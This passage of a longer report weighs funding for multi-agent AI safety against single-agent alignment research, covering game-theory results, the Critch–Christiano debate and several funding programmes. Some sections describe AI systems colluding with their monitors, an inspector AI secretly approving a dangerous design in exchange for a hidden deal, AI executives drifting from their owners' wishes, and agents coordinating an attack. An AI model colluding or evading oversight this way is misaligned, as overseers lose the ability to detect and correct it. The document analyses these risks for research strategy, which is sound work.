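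Sourbut and colleagues also show that alignment alone guarantees very little. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two perfectly loyal and rational agents both defect, so each principal gets 0.98 less than if both had cooperated. Nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage, and the one who claims slightly less gets a small bonus. Each undercuts the other until both claim the minimum. As the number of possible claims grows, the two agents' preferences become almost identical, yet they still lose nearly everything.

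Another result is that each of the paper's four measures (alignment and capability, for individual agents and for the group) can take any value while the other three stay the same, so success on one doesn't logically guarantee success on another. In practice they may still rise together, because a more capable AI might be better at understanding both its principal and its rivals.

### Adding and guaranteeing

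The theorem bounds the loss by the sum of three terms, so cutting the cooperation term by 3 lowers the bound by 3 however bad alignment is. This suggests that single-agent and multi-agent research are independent, and that each term is worth reducing by itself. But the bound doesn't predict the actual loss, and it guarantees nothing if it is higher than the largest possible loss.

Suppose the principals can lose at most 10, and the alignment, cooperation and calibration terms are 6, 5 and 1. These add up to a ceiling of 12 on the loss, which is above the maximum, so it guarantees nothing. Cutting the cooperation term to 2 lowers the ceiling to 9 and guarantees the principals 1 point out of 10. If the alignment term were 2 instead of 6, the same cut would lower the ceiling from 8 to 5 and raise the guarantee from 2 points to 5. The cut adds 1 point to the guarantee when alignment is poor and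 3 when it is good, so the two kinds of research are complements for someone who wants a guarantee. Once the ceiling is well below the maximum loss, each further cut adds the same amount regardless of the other terms, and the two kinds of research become independent. A complete guarantee requires all three terms to be zero.

The paper's example of two self-driving cars shows how much the answer can depend on luck. Each car takes either the motorway or a beach road, and traffic slows both if they choose the same one. Both cars prefer the motorway, but the first car's passenger would rather take the beach road for the view. The paper's payoffs give the following totals for the two passengers, out of a possible 10.

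| | Each car pursues its own preferences | The cars cooperate perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Cars' preferences as they are | 5 | 6 or 10 |
| Cars perfectly aligned with their passengers | 6 or 10 | 10 |

Where there are two numbers, the cars could settle on more than one outcome. If they always settle on the worse one, alignment alone adds 1, cooperation alone adds 1, and both together add 5, so they are complements. If they always settle on the better one, either alone adds 5 and the other adds nothing more, so they are substitutes. A cautious funder and an optimistic one could therefore disagree about whether alignment makes cooperation research redundant, even for the same road.

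Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy when there are few options. Games with up to about 1,000 outcomes showed the same overall pattern, but the ceiling was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. In another 100,000 simulated games, poor calibration could hurt the principals even when the agents were perfectly aligned and cooperated perfectly.

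These simulations check the mathematics but provide little evidence about real AI. The payoffs were random numbers, each principal had exactly one agent, and the principals couldn't act for themselves. Real developers also don't know their systems' preferences as numerical payoffs. The researchers found alignment much easier to estimate from limited data than capabilities, partly because estimating capabilities requires observing agents acting both alone and together. If that holds for real systems, developers will find it easier to show progress on alignment than on cooperation.

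### When each relation holds

The answer differs across kinds of multi-agent research, but we can sort particular kinds by comparing how much they help when alignment succeeds and when it fails.

| Kind of multi-agent work | If alignment succeeds | If alignment fails | Relation to single-agent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on threats and bargaining for people who supervise aligned systems | Prevents early commitments that nobody wants | Little use, since the systems ignore it | Complements |
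| Bargaining theory that AI assistants could work out in time | Little use, since assistants can do it | Little use | Mostly redundant |
| Training that doesn't reward harming rivals | Little use, since alignment removes spite | May prevent the worst conflicts | Substitutes |
| Detecting collusion between an AI system and its monitor | Little use, since neither wants to collude | Lets people catch it | Substitutes |
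| Limits that stop one agent's error from spreading to others | Contains honest mistakes | Contains some harmful actions too | Roughly independent |

Whether single-agent alignment replaces multi-agent research or needs it affects how many people should do multi-agent research. In the earlier example, a multipolar future had a 50% chance, and multi-agent research was worth 0.3 in that future and nothing in a unipolar one. Suppose the 0.3 is an average over success and failure in single-agent alignment, each equally likely. The next table shows how the best number of multi-agent researchers out of 1,000 changes with the chance of success if the value of single-agent work stays at 1.

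| Chance that alignment succeeds | Complements (0.6 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails) | Independent (0.3 either way) | Substitutes (0 if it succeeds, 0.6 if it fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 | 130 | 194 |
| 50% | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 80% | 194 | 130 | 57 |

In this example, a funder whose confidence in alignment rises from 20% to 80% should more than triple the multi-agent workforce if multi-agent work complements single-agent work, and cut it by about 70% if it is a substitute. The numbers are invented, and a full calculation would also adjust the value of single-agent work.

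One kind of research can also lower the value of another by getting in its way. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that work on intent alignment at best takes resources from aligning AI with society as a whole, and at worst makes that task harder if intent-aligned AGI arrives first. It argues that a system aligned with society should come first because it could help prevent the harm that systems loyal to particular people might do. By the sign test the two kinds of research would be substitutes, even though the post considers society-wide alignment more important. The argument assumes that a system can be aligned with society before anyone has learned to align one with a single person. That is doubtful, since training a system to respect laws and courts probably uses many of the same methods as training it to follow a person's instructions.

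Funders who disagree only about how likely alignment is to succeed may therefore want different multi-agent research. Those who are more optimistic have more reason to pay for bargaining guidance for the supervisors of aligned systems, while those who are more pessimistic have more reason to pay for training methods that don't reward spite.

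## The dispute over multi-agent research as a good bet or a distraction

Some researchers doubt that multi-agent problems should draw many people away from single-agent alignment. In 2021 Critch, Christiano and several others argued about this in the comments under one of Critch's posts. Critch said he wasn't asking Christiano to give up alignment research. Christiano accepted that the world would be safer if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that some AI research could help. The two still disagreed about which area an additional researcher should work on.

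### Critch's argument

In 2020 Critch wrote that about half his motive for comparing research areas was a worry that progress with one person and one AI system would not be enough to keep humanity safe. His argument has five premises:

1. Once developers can build powerful AI that reliably serves one customer, economic, social and political pressure will push them to sell it, so many people and institutions will have it.
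2. With so many capable systems acting at once, the world will become much harder to understand, and people will lose track of important events.
3. Events will move too fast for people to supervise, so algorithms will have to hold the combined behaviour of other algorithms to account.
4. Those algorithms will need broadly agreed principles, which Critch calls an algorithmic social contract, and the fields that could supply them are far from ready.
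5. People have to work on the principles themselves, because if they leave the job to future AI systems, they won't be able to check the answers.

Critch admits that powerful AI might stay in a few hands and welcomes research for that case. He also considers whether people could agree to slow down or stop using the technology while they adjusted, but doubts that current legal norms are strong enough for that.

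The step from complexity to danger needs the most support, since nobody fully understands today's economy either. Critch calculates that if AI systems perform a risky operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for people to be even 55% sure that none causes a disaster. A system that looks almost perfectly aligned in a test could fall well short of that. But the calculation treats every failure as final. If people could catch and reverse 99.9% of failures, each operation would need to be only about 99.94% safe, so the argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo.

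### Failures without a culprit

Critch's 2020 survey described no concrete disasters. Critch (2021) added some in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the main story, the Production Web, software companies sell programs that can do a manager's job. Businesses that use them decide faster, and the rest fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, replace their workers with software and robots, and adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow. Goods become so cheap that harm to consumers is hard to prove in court. Board members can't tell whether their own companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water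 and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries give way or lose influence. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

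Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, Critch argues, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not change the outcome, because competition will push another company into its place. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming or sidelining people, reducing competitive pressure, and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

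A second story, Flash War, unfolds faster. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each promises all-out retaliation to deter an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A more accurate detector would make the war less likely, but so would an agreement that replaced the threats.

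Stories like these show how a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. One reviewer has every new researcher they mentor study the post, but doubted its assumption that most of the economy always adopts the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object. Another reviewer called the post a distraction, arguing that the biggest dangers come from AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

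### Research before regulation

Critch thinks computer scientists can best help humanity survive by preparing for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on developers to bring about or avoid effects on society as a whole. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction." He urges researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and publish honest partial solutions before lawmakers need them. As with accountability research, a working method makes it harder for companies to claim that a rule is impossible to follow.

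Critch sees research on fairness and interpretability as a response to existing demands. He expects computational social choice to meet a later demand, when the public asks technology companies to make AI that benefits society and that society can control. He values the European Union's data protection law, despite its flaws, partly because legislators can now improve it without first deciding whether to regulate data at all.

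The argument gives a reason to start early, but it also applies to much single-agent work, such as a better test for deception. It favours multi-agent research only where a missing technique is holding back a rule. Lawmakers who could already write a rule on pricing algorithms but lack the votes to pass it would gain little from another technique.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano thought the Production Web stories described ordinary failures of single-agent alignment, which good alignment would basically resolve. He asked why a company's AI would maximise production if it were aligned with the shareholders, and argued that an aligned company would also automate and trade at full speed but would spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity.

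Critch replied with an example in which an automated chief executive starts out well aligned. At first it meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip them, even after it warns the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards don't reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch called this mainly a failure of bargaining between boards.

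Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content with each decision but drifts away from what the owner really wants. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition prevents the repair. If a check-in takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is alignment itself.

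They also disagreed about how much human values cost a competitor. Christiano imagined people who save 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, their share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share people save, the loss is smaller still, about 31%. Slow decisions, however, might cost far more than spending does:

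| Growth rate of a company that keeps human oversight, relative to its rivals | Share of its original position left after the economy grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 96% | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 1% |

Competition hardly threatens oversight if it reduces companies' growth by 1%, but if it cuts growth in half, nearly all the companies that keep it become insignificant unless the others agree to keep it too. Neither researcher had a measurement of how much oversight reduces growth.

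A third participant thought aligned AI would make the necessary agreement easy. The United States, its allies and China produce roughly 40% of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computer chips. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, including them, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. This participant thought reasonably effective alignment would remove well over half the risk.

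Critch doubted that leaders would have a clear moment to act. In his example, a faction in one country starts to value efficiency above everything else, too gradually to alarm anyone. The country pulls ahead, and its rival copies the faction's methods to keep up. Critch thought such factions would cooperate with each other more easily than their countries could, because they share simple values. Christiano asked how, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would earn less and lose ground to one that sold them. Competition would therefore discourage the cooperation that Critch's argument requires. Critch never answered this with a concrete example, and it remains a weak point in his case.

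Critch put the chance that rival cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He said both figures had fallen significantly in the previous three years.

Critch and Christiano drew opposite conclusions about new researchers. Critch expected large companies to keep paying for alignment, so he would steer people about to join ordinary AI research towards problems with many people and many AI systems. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's stories, wealthy companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail. He also thought that helping existing people and institutions coordinate would generally do more good than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. A funder who accepts Critch's diagnosis could still choose treaty design over computer science.

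One participant, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that the stories stop being plausible if people solve either alignment or coordination. He leaned towards having the next technical researcher work on alignment, but thought that the researcher's own interests mattered more. Critch strongly agreed that interest matters more.

### Would misaligned systems bargain with people?

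Some critics expect multi-agent research to be wasted if alignment fails. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences and so can't take part in agreements between them. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and exclude humanity.

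He also rejects plans that use one AI to check another. Suppose one AI secretly wants only staples and designs a tiny machine, and another secretly wants only paperclips and inspects the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves the design. An inspector that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve a dangerous design, and people never see the deal.

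If Yudkowsky is right, a balance of power among misaligned systems wouldn't protect people, and making those systems better at cooperating could make things worse. But he calls the outcome natural and obvious without deriving it from a model of the systems' goals or strength.

The best reply is that his argument describes systems that can verify each other's commitments by reasoning about code, and weaker systems will come first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through messages that investigators could later read. While AI systems still have to leave such traces to collude, research on detecting collusion can help people catch misaligned systems. That research loses much of its value once systems can make deals without leaving a trace.

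Yudkowsky's argument also covers only the case in which every system is misaligned. An aligned superintelligence could check the others' code and bargain for people, so knowing how it should handle threats and promises might matter a great deal. If every system is misaligned, single-agent alignment research has failed too, but unlike most multi-agent research, it can make that outcome less likely. A funder who expects alignment to fail therefore has a good reason to prefer single-agent research.

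### Does alignment come first?

Another objection is that every good future requires alignment, so researchers should solve it before they turn to anything else.

Suppose a good future depends on two steps. Developers must first align the most powerful systems, which has probability *a*. The world must then avoid disaster in how those systems and their owners interact, which has probability *w* if the first step succeeds. The chance of a good future is *a* × *w*. Raising *a* by one percentage point adds *w* points to that chance, and raising *w* by one point adds *a* points.

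| Chance that alignment succeeds (*a*) | Chance that things then go well (*w*) | Gain from one more point of *a* | Gain from one more point of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Alignment is equally necessary in all three rows, but it is the better target only in the top one. A funder also has to consider how much one more researcher would raise each probability. Suppose 950 people do single-agent work and 50 do multi-agent work, and that doubling either group raises its own probability by the same number of points. One more multi-agent researcher would then raise *w* 19 times as much as one more single-agent researcher would raise *a*, which outweighs alignment's eightfold advantage in the top row. The assumption of equal gains is generous to multi-agent work, because nobody knows whether doubling that group would achieve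 as much.

In the 2021 discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a more practical version of the objection, based on timing. She suggested that once people had aligned AI, they could ask it to design cooperative AI. Systems that weren't yet cooperative would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. She thought it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but she wanted more research on the question.

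The benefit of leaving cooperation research to aligned AI depends on how much time the AI would have. Suppose the research needs 20 years of work at today's pace, aligned AI works ten times as fast, and the first irreversible decisions come one year after the first aligned systems. AI could then do ten years' worth of the work in time, and people would have to do the other ten beforehand. If AI works 20 times as fast, or has two years instead of one, it could do all of the work. If it has only six months, people would need to do 15 years' worth first.

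Critch calls leaving questions of social choice to future AI "a terrible idea", because people who have never studied them couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. The argument is persuasive for questions about how to weigh different people's interests, which have no answer that an outsider can simply verify, but less so for mathematics, where checking a proof is often much easier than finding one.

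He also compares today's alignment researchers with the AI researchers who once told him it was too soon to worry about alignment. The comparison shows that experts can dismiss a problem too early, but not that alignment work in 2011 achieved more than the same work would have in 2018, which is what a funder needs to know.

Critch also argues that alignment research can do harm, because companies release powerful systems sooner when those systems do what customers want. Earlier release would leave governments less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano saw a conflict between this argument and the Production Web, in which companies adopt systems that are not reliably aligned. Critch answered that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to benefit its owner, which is a much lower standard than being safe among many competing systems. If he is right, a small improvement in alignment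 could lead a company to release a system sooner without making it safe among those competitors. Both thought they were unlikely to agree about release dates, partly because much of the evidence is confidential.

### Cooperation, deception and faster deployment

Multi-agent research may also give AI systems dangerous skills. To cooperate, an agent has to understand what others want, communicate with them and make believable commitments, and a swindler or blackmailer needs the same skills. In a personal introduction to the field, an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that these skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. This adds to Critch's worry that multi-agent reinforcement learning will mostly speed up the deployment of fleets of machines.

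The Foundation employee answered that other AI developers are already building these skills, and that the field should study them and encourage the beneficial uses ahead of the harmful ones. That defence works only if the research advances safeguards more than it advances the skills. Suppose collusion between companies' agents does the public 10 units of harm a month. A project that gives agents the necessary skill one month early adds 10 units of harm. If the project also brings forward by a year a detector that prevents 80% of the harm, it prevents 96 units. If the detector prevents only 5%, the project prevents 6 units and does net harm.

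Projects therefore differ greatly in how much they favor people over agents. A method for detecting secret messages between agents helps people far more than it helps the agents, while training agents to read their opponents' intentions better doesn't favor people in this way. Dispositions such as a readiness to accept a fair offer, which make agents easier to deal with and are of little use to a swindler, fall in between. Critch gives similar advice about the theory of what an agent is. He thinks applying it to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability is probably good on balance, but is less sure about using it to speed up AI in general.

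Christiano compared better cooperation with giving people bigger brains. Both help people solve problems, but both also bring future problems closer, since human activity causes most of them. He thought better cooperation had a better balance of benefit and harm than bigger brains, but a worse one than helping people and institutions hold more accurate beliefs. Critch agreed but cautioned that some true beliefs make cooperation harder. For example, someone who learns exactly how likely others are to cheat may decide to cheat first.

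The objection that improving AI systems' skills speeds up their deployment applies to both kinds of research. Single-agent alignment makes individual agents more useful, and methods for coordinating agents make groups of them more useful. A funder who rejects multi-agent projects for this reason should apply the same standard to single-agent alignment projects.

### From simple games to frontier systems

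Much of the theory and many of the early experiments in multi-agent research involve small games with invented payoffs, or simple programs that learn by trial and error. Their lessons may not apply to the most capable language models, which learn from human writing and can discuss what they are doing. Methods of training agents to cooperate have yet to reach frontier systems, as the Singapore Consensus noted.

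Some results are more likely than others to apply to future AI systems. A theorem holds for any system that meets its assumptions, though real systems may not meet them. Sourbut and colleagues' finding that perfectly loyal agents can leave both principals worse off doesn't depend on how the agents are built. A trained behavior is much less likely to carry over, because it is specific to the model that learned it. Tests fall somewhere in between, since researchers can run them on each new model even though the old scores mean little.

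Yudkowsky raises the same doubt about alignment. If training stops a weak AI from seizing power in a toy setting, he expects the result to be shallow patches that would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence. A funder convinced by this has a reason to discount much of both fields.

Cheap experiments can be worthwhile even if few of their results carry over to frontier systems. Suppose $1 million pays for either ten experiments on simple programs, whose results each have a 10% chance of holding for frontier systems, or one experiment on a frontier system, whose result has an 80% chance of holding for the next generation. The simple experiments produce one lasting result on average, against 0.8 for the frontier experiment. But the funder doesn't know which of the ten results last until somebody tests them all on frontier systems, and that may cost more than the original experiments.

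Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting with current models, as Srinivasan and colleagues did and as Anthropic did in its own tests of groups. The 2025 proposal *system level safety evaluations* would use groups of AI agents to attack defensive institutions and test whether those institutions hold up against coordinated opponents. The results would also show how well current AI systems can work together. Even then, a result from one model may not hold for another, since the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task varied widely across models.

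### What each side would have to estimate

The two sides could make much of their disagreement measurable by putting numbers on the beliefs in this table.

| Quantity | Supporters of more multi-agent work expect | Critics expect | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk from competing AI systems that would remain if each system were intent-aligned | A large share | Very little | Groups that do harm although every agent's principal approves of its decisions |
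| Growth that a company loses by keeping people in charge of its AI | Enough to force companies to give up control | About 1%, or a little more | Trials of similar businesses with and without human approval |
| Effect of one more outside researcher on the chance that alignment succeeds | Small, because companies already pay for the work | Still large | How often companies adopt alignment methods that outsiders developed |
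| Work that aligned AI could do on cooperation before anyone makes an irreversible decision | Too little | Most of what people need | Measured speed-ups in this kind of research, and how soon AI gets authority over contracts or weapons |
| Chance that people can detect a deal between dangerous misaligned systems | High enough to be useful | Near zero | How often monitors catch collusion as models become more capable |
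| Months by which research speeds up safeguards, minus months by which it speeds up harmful uses | Above zero | Below zero | Whether products that use published methods also adopt the safeguards |
| Share of results from simple games that hold for frontier systems | High enough to justify the cost | Too low | Repeating a random sample of published experiments on current models |
| Years by which a working technique brings forward a rule that requires it | Several | Close to zero | Dates of past techniques and of the rules that followed them |

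Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about what share of the risk would remain after alignment. Critch challenged his critics to identify a single decision in one of his stories that showed an AI to be badly misaligned with its user. Researchers could run a similar test on real models by having AI systems manage competing companies in a simulated market, each owned by a person, and asking the owners afterwards whether they would have approved each decision if they had understood it. Critch's view would gain support if the market collapsed in many runs where the owners would have approved every decision, and Christiano's would if nearly every collapse included a decision that an owner would have rejected.

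The owners would have to judge each decision before learning how the run ended, because people who know about a disaster tend to disapprove of everything that led to it. They would also need to say whether they would have approved a decision only because their rivals were doing the same thing. Critch's example of an automated chief executive falls into this category, and the two researchers would count it differently.

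How much human approval slows a business may be easier to measure. A company with many similar branches could let AI place orders and set prices on its own in half of them, and require a manager's approval in the rest. A 1% difference in growth after a year would favour Christiano's view, and a 20% difference would favour Critch's. The trial would probably understate the slowdown in a future where AI systems make decisions much faster than they do now, because waiting an hour for a manager's approval holds up a fast business more than a slow one.

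## How funders divide their money

Funders have had to commit money before anyone has made those measurements. Since 2021 they have paid for multi-agent work through four channels: a charity that funds little else, a call for proposals shared by several organisations, a British government programme, and general AI safety funds that also accept multi-agent projects.

### A charity for cooperative AI

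The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment. An early version of its website credits the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, which became Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The donor now operates as Macroscopic Ventures, the name used in the Foundation's 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*.

The Foundation chooses projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but it defines the first two strictly. A result that matters within a researcher's own discipline isn't important enough unless it also helps people build more cooperative AI. If several groups are racing to solve a problem, the Foundation gives it low priority, because somebody will probably solve it anyway. In response to the objection that cooperative abilities are dual-use, it also wants its research to advance universally beneficial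 skills faster than skills that also help an agent deceive or threaten.

By July 2025 the Foundation had published details of 17 grants. They range from £10,000 to $500,000 and add up to $3.7 million at approximate exchange rates, about a quarter of the founding commitment. Four more grants from 2025 had not yet been listed. The table sorts the 17 by main subject, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

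| Main subject | Grants | Total | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of how well AI agents cooperate | 4 | $1.23M | 33% | A contest in which 117 teams submitted agents to face unfamiliar partners |
| Theory of cooperation | 4 | $0.95M | 26% | A game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University |
| People's judgements, preferences and negotiations | 3 | $0.95M | 26% | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
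| Training agents to adapt to others or influence them | 3 | $0.37M | 10% | Agents that quickly learn a new team's conventions |
| Spite, coercion and threats to peace | 3 | $0.20M | 5% | Ways to measure how well an AI system can coerce |

Conflict gets the smallest share, although many supporters of the field consider it the most serious danger. The Foundation seems to be correcting this, since all three of its grants on conflict are among its latest five. One went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, to study whether a model that sees more spiteful behaviour in its training data is more likely to become spiteful in later training. The Center's case for training methods that don't reward spite lacked evidence on this question.

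The Foundation's rules mostly assume a future with many powerful AI systems. According to its fellowship rules, as reproduced in Granted AI's directory *1,000+ Opportunities*, the Foundation generally won't support work on aligning one AI system with one person. It is also much less likely to support research on agents that share all their goals.

The grants about people are an exception, because some of them would be useful even if one system dominated. A Harvard project, for example, looks for ways to combine many people's wishes into one policy for an AI system. One method multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first policy has the higher sum (11 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 10). If the system then scores everything for the second person three times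 as high, the second policy has the higher sum (16 against 13) and still has the higher product (48 against 30). Multiplying therefore avoids the calibration error that Sourbut and colleagues describe, in which one principal's wishes count for too much only because of the scale used to score them.

### Ten million dollars for agents with different principals

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org announced a joint call worth up to $10 million for research on multi-agent AI safety. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that funds research, ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) is a British public body, and Google.org is Google's charitable arm. The announcements, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt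 Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), don't break the total down by partner.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the smaller tier or $300,000 to $1 million in the larger one, for one or two years. The money would fund ten projects at the larger tier's limit or 33 at the smaller tier's. If the partners split it evenly between the tiers and every grant reached its limit, it would fund five large projects and 16 small ones.

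At $150,000 a year per researcher, $10 million pays for about 67 years of work, or 33 people for two years. That is more than the 20 to 25 FTEs in the 2025 head count who worked on theory and tools for several AIs. Computing costs would reduce the number of researchers, perhaps by a lot, because the partners want experiments on large groups of the most capable models.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four research areas. The last column of the table is a judgement based on whether a project would still be useful if one organisation controlled every agent.

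| Research area | Example of a suitable project | Useful if one developer dominates? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | A simulated market where many agents use tools and remember earlier dealings | Mostly, since it could also test copies of one model |
| Science of agent networks | Measuring how an attack spreads from agent to agent | Mostly |
| Agent infrastructure | Reputation systems and credible commitments for agents whose owners don't trust each other | Little, unless the developer rents agents to rivals |
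| Oversight and control | Tracing a failure back through a chain of agents | Partly, since an owner with full access may have simpler methods |

The partners put special weight on testbeds because they expect the other three areas to depend on them. Testbeds are also among the projects most likely to stay useful if the future turns out unipolar, but applicants get no credit for that. The partners want research on agents that work for different principals and rule out any solution that needs one principal in charge of every agent. That would exclude the most reliable remedy in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, a safety lead with authority to change any part of the system.

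The partners also exclude single-agent safety, AI that helps people cooperate with each other, and technical work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power. A funder who expected one developer to win would probably give that last subject high priority. The partners exclude research on simple games too, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic groups of capable agents. This exclusion addresses the criticism that much multi-agent research studies systems unlike the ones that matter.

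Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to tell applicants the results in autumn 2026. As of 24 November, the Cooperative AI Foundation's website named no recipients, so outsiders cannot yet check how the reviewers applied their rules.

### Philanthropic fit

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists philanthropic fit as one of the selection criteria. This criterion is whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The other criteria include rigour, impact, feasibility and cost.

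A project on agents that overwrite one customer's files would fail the test, because the developer already loses sales over the problem. Projects on price spikes caused by interactions between electricity traders' agents, or on pricing agents that overcharge, would pass, because no company gains enough from a solution to pay for it alone.

The criterion improves on simply counting researchers because it requires an explanation of why a field is neglected. A field may have no researchers only because the work is useless.

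Most basic research, including much single-agent alignment research, suffers from some market failure, so philanthropic fit can't show that multi-agent research deserves the money more. The argument for favoring multi-agent research depends instead on the restriction to several principals.

A strict reading would also reject some good projects, because companies often solve a problem late. Suppose a type of agent failure does $2 million of harm a year, and companies would fix it after five years. A $1 million project that produced the fix after two years would prevent $6 million of harm. Reviewers would do better to estimate how much sooner a grant would solve a problem than to decide whether companies would ever solve it.

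Google DeepMind's involvement in the call is useful because the company knows better than a charity which problems developers are already solving. But a company that builds agents also gains when charities pay for safety work it would otherwise have had to fund itself. The rules limit this somewhat, since for-profit companies can join projects as partners but can't lead them.

### A British government programme

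ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, has a budget of nearly £50 million, more than six times that of the joint call, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme aims to let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, online and in the physical world.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has three parts. The first is the Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. The programme promises the strongest teams a share of a multi-million-pound prize pool. The second part pays for open-source tools for negotiation, security checks and reporting that others can verify. The third pays for fundamental research.

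ARIA (2026) issued its first call for the last two parts in February. Grants can be up to £3 million and last up to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so the largest could be nearly four times the limit for a project in the joint call. ARIA now accepts proposals all year and reviews them every three months. It expects some new grants to fill gaps found through the existing projects.

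The first recipients include a team at the University of Cambridge that embeds watermarks, or hidden identifying marks, in the movements of robots. Another, at the University of Edinburgh, examines the security of the protocols agents use with each other. ARIA has started with two teams in fundamental research. One is studying whether developers can build confidentiality into an AI system, and the other is training models to accompany each answer with a proof that others can check.

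ARIA wants agents that stay secure where other agents may be hostile, so it expects many independent systems. Its Scaling Trust programme may also be partly an attempt to make that future more likely. According to the joint call, which cites ARIA's programme thesis as an inspiration, agents that could make secure contracts without intermediaries might preserve pluralism. Trying to bring about a multipolar future is worthwhile only for a funder with good reasons to prefer one.

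Some of the research would still be useful if the future had one powerful AI system instead of the many ARIA expects. A person using a single system also benefits if it can prove its answers, and a secure container for running an agent works regardless of who owns the other agents. But contracts between agents that distrust each other would lose most of their value if one developer could enforce agreements itself.

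Much of the programme is also closer to building a product than to safety research. Critch's worry about multi-agent reinforcement learning applies here, since good tools for trade between agents will lead companies to deploy more of them. ARIA would have to argue that the safeguards advance faster than deployment does, and the Arena might provide evidence. The programme would have improved safety if the winners' agents resisted attacks much better than ordinary commercial agents, but would mostly have sped up deployment if they only traded better.

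### General AI safety funds

The general funds are harder to judge because they don't say how much of their money goes to multi-agent work.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is among the largest funders of alignment research. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, and more than £27 million was available for its research, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the British science ministry (DSIT). That would be about £450,000 per project if the first round used all the money. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund covers economics, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). Game theory could mean research on bargaining between rival systems, but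 researchers also use it to design ways for one person to supervise one AI system, so its inclusion is little evidence of how much money goes to multi-agent research.

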